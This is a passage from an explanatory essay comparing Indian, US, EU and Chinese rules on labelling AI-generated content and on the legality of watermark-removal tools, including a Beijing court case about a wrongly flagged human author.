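India amended its Information Technology rules in February 2026, effective on the 20th. Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the result prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with an identifier. They must not let users remove or suppress the label or the metadata. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic posts. A platform that knowingly lets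 violations pass can lose "safe harbour", its protection from liability for what users post.

The Indian rules make a visible mark compulsory, so they increase A, the value of a clean picture. An October 2025 draft would have increased it far more by requiring a label that covered at least a tenth of the image. Few clients would accept a product picture with such a label, and many designers would have removed it. The final version requires only that the label be prominent. It also exempts routine editing such as colour correction, noise reduction and compression, which should spare photographers the kind of trouble they had with the "Made with AI" label.

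The sanction, loss of safe harbour, falls on the service, so a user who crops out the label on a laptop faces no specific penalty for it. But a large platform has a strong reason to detect the unlabelled post, because losing that protection could expose it to lawsuits over many posts.

In the United States, Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced the COPIED Act in July 2024 and again in April 2025, when it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would forbid anyone to knowingly remove, alter or disable provenance information, such as AI watermarks, to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and the owners of affected content could all sue. Large platforms could not remove the information for any purpose except security research.

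This test of intent fits AI marks better than section 1202, because a claimant would have to connect the removal to deception rather than to copyright infringement. It would cover the jewellery seller but not the parent who removes the location from a family photo. Its chances of becoming law are hard to judge. Of the 43 mostly American bills and laws that Fábrega and colleagues collected up to January 2025, 36 had failed.

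Deception law already applies to some of the same content. The FTC bans fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones from people who don't exist, and violations can cost up to roughly $50,000 each, according to Barnes & Thornburg. A review praising the lamp from an invented customer would break that rule with or without a watermark.

### Is it lawful to offer a remover?

Guillaume Meyer, whose free tool for Claude's text drew much attention in August, told Business Insider that he fully supports labelling the source of content and objects only to this kind of watermark. IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026) reports his view that the watermark is the wrong solution to a real problem because it treats authorship as all or nothing.

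Edwards doubts that this excuse lets developers do whatever they like, but she thinks Meyer breaks nothing in the AI Act, since its marking duties bind providers of AI systems and not third parties. The remaining legal risks are Anthropic's terms of use, though she doubts the company would sue over them, and British hacking law, which makes it a crime to make or sell a tool intended or likely to be used for unauthorised access to computers. She concludes that removal tools probably don't qualify, since every text editor strips metadata. That seems right, because someone who scrubs a file on their own laptop isn't getting into anyone else's computer.

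Meyer's tool regenerates text with AI, and anyone who offers such a tool may have to mark the new text under the EU AI Act, according to an opinion given to Business Insider and also reported by IT之家. If so, the tool would have to add a watermark to the text from which it had just removed one. The same reasoning would cover tools that remove watermarks from images by redrawing them with a diffusion model. Publishing the code for free wouldn't help, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to the marking rules in Article 50.

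The best argument for the developer of a paraphrasing tool is that Article 50 doesn't require providers to mark the output of a system that doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning, and a good paraphraser keeps the meaning. But it also replaces most of the words by design, so the exception seems a poor fit. No court has decided the question. A program that only deletes metadata would escape the duty regardless of this exception, because it generates nothing.

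The law is much clearer in China, where Article 10 bans supplying tools or services for malicious removal. Some sellers describe their products as photo editors that stop platforms from treating a picture as a duplicate. Chen Qiugu, a lawyer in Shenzhen, told the Southern Metropolis Daily that this description doesn't protect sellers who also advertise "de-AI", "anti-detection" or a guaranteed pass through platform checks, because those words show their intent. A seller who knows that customers use the tool for fraud or to fabricate evidence may also commit the crime of assisting online criminal activity. Chen wants marketplaces to screen out such listings.

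A ban on removal tools works mainly through C, by making the tools harder to find. It works best on casual users, who depend on a shop or an app store. It has very little effect on free code that thousands of people have already bookmarked, and none on ordinary chatbots that will paraphrase a paragraph on request.

### The burden on honest users

Edwards has doubts about labelling duties in general. She argues that ordinary people will accept marks that appear automatically, but unscrupulous people will evade them and people who care strongly about free expression will find services without them. She compares these duties to the "hopeless history" of laws that required senders to label spam.

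The sanctions give this objection some force. Among the rules in force, only China's punish removal as such, and its campaigns have mostly reached people who had also done something else wrong. Meanwhile, the compliance work falls on people who intend to obey. A European publisher that relies on human review to avoid labelling AI-assisted text needs an editor who examines the substance, someone with legal responsibility for the publication, and preferably a record of both. Barnes & Thornburg warn that a grammar check doesn't count. A large newspaper already has such procedures, but a two-person charity that writes about public health may not. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that compliance is no easier for providers in some settings. It finds that tracking which parts of a text came from AI isn't feasible in automated fact-checking, where editors revise the text repeatedly and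 the model answers differently each time.

Enforcement of labelling rules can penalise people who used no AI. 法治日报's *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释* (2026) describes the case of a Chinese writer named Tang, whose original text was classified as unlabelled AI writing by a content platform's algorithm. The platform hid the text and barred Tang from posting. Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued. The platform told the Beijing Internet Court that its detection method was a trade secret that it didn't have to explain to users.

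The court ruled for Tang. It accepted that platforms may check for AI content, but held that a penalty needs a reasonable basis. Tang had composed the text on the spot, so it was unrealistic to demand drafts as proof of authorship. The platform controlled the whole process and could fairly be expected to account for the result. It was required to unhide the text and delete the violation from its records. The court's caseload on platform penalties of every kind rose from 311 in 2024 to 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026. Tang's case shows that the harm is real, but the court didn't publish how many of these cases involved AI labels, so it's unclear how common the harm is.

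Edwards fears that platforms will come to treat a mark, or a missing one, as a sign that content is deceptive. She cites a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 which found that no major platform was yet filtering content by its watermark. Tang's platform did something similar when it hid a text for lacking a label. Article 6 may encourage this, since it requires platforms to flag suspected AI content that is unlabelled, and a platform that fears the regulator has more reason to flag too much than too little.

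Still, the objection is much stronger against some of these duties than others. Marking at the source takes no effort from the user, and a mandate may be the only way to get it, since providers have commercial reasons not to do it. Penalties based on guesswork are what hurt honest users. The Beijing ruling reduces that danger by making the platform justify its decision, but it also makes it harder to punish people who did remove a label. A platform can show a court a signed credential or a watermark match. Once someone has stripped both, it has only a classifier's output, the kind of evidence that failed against Tang.
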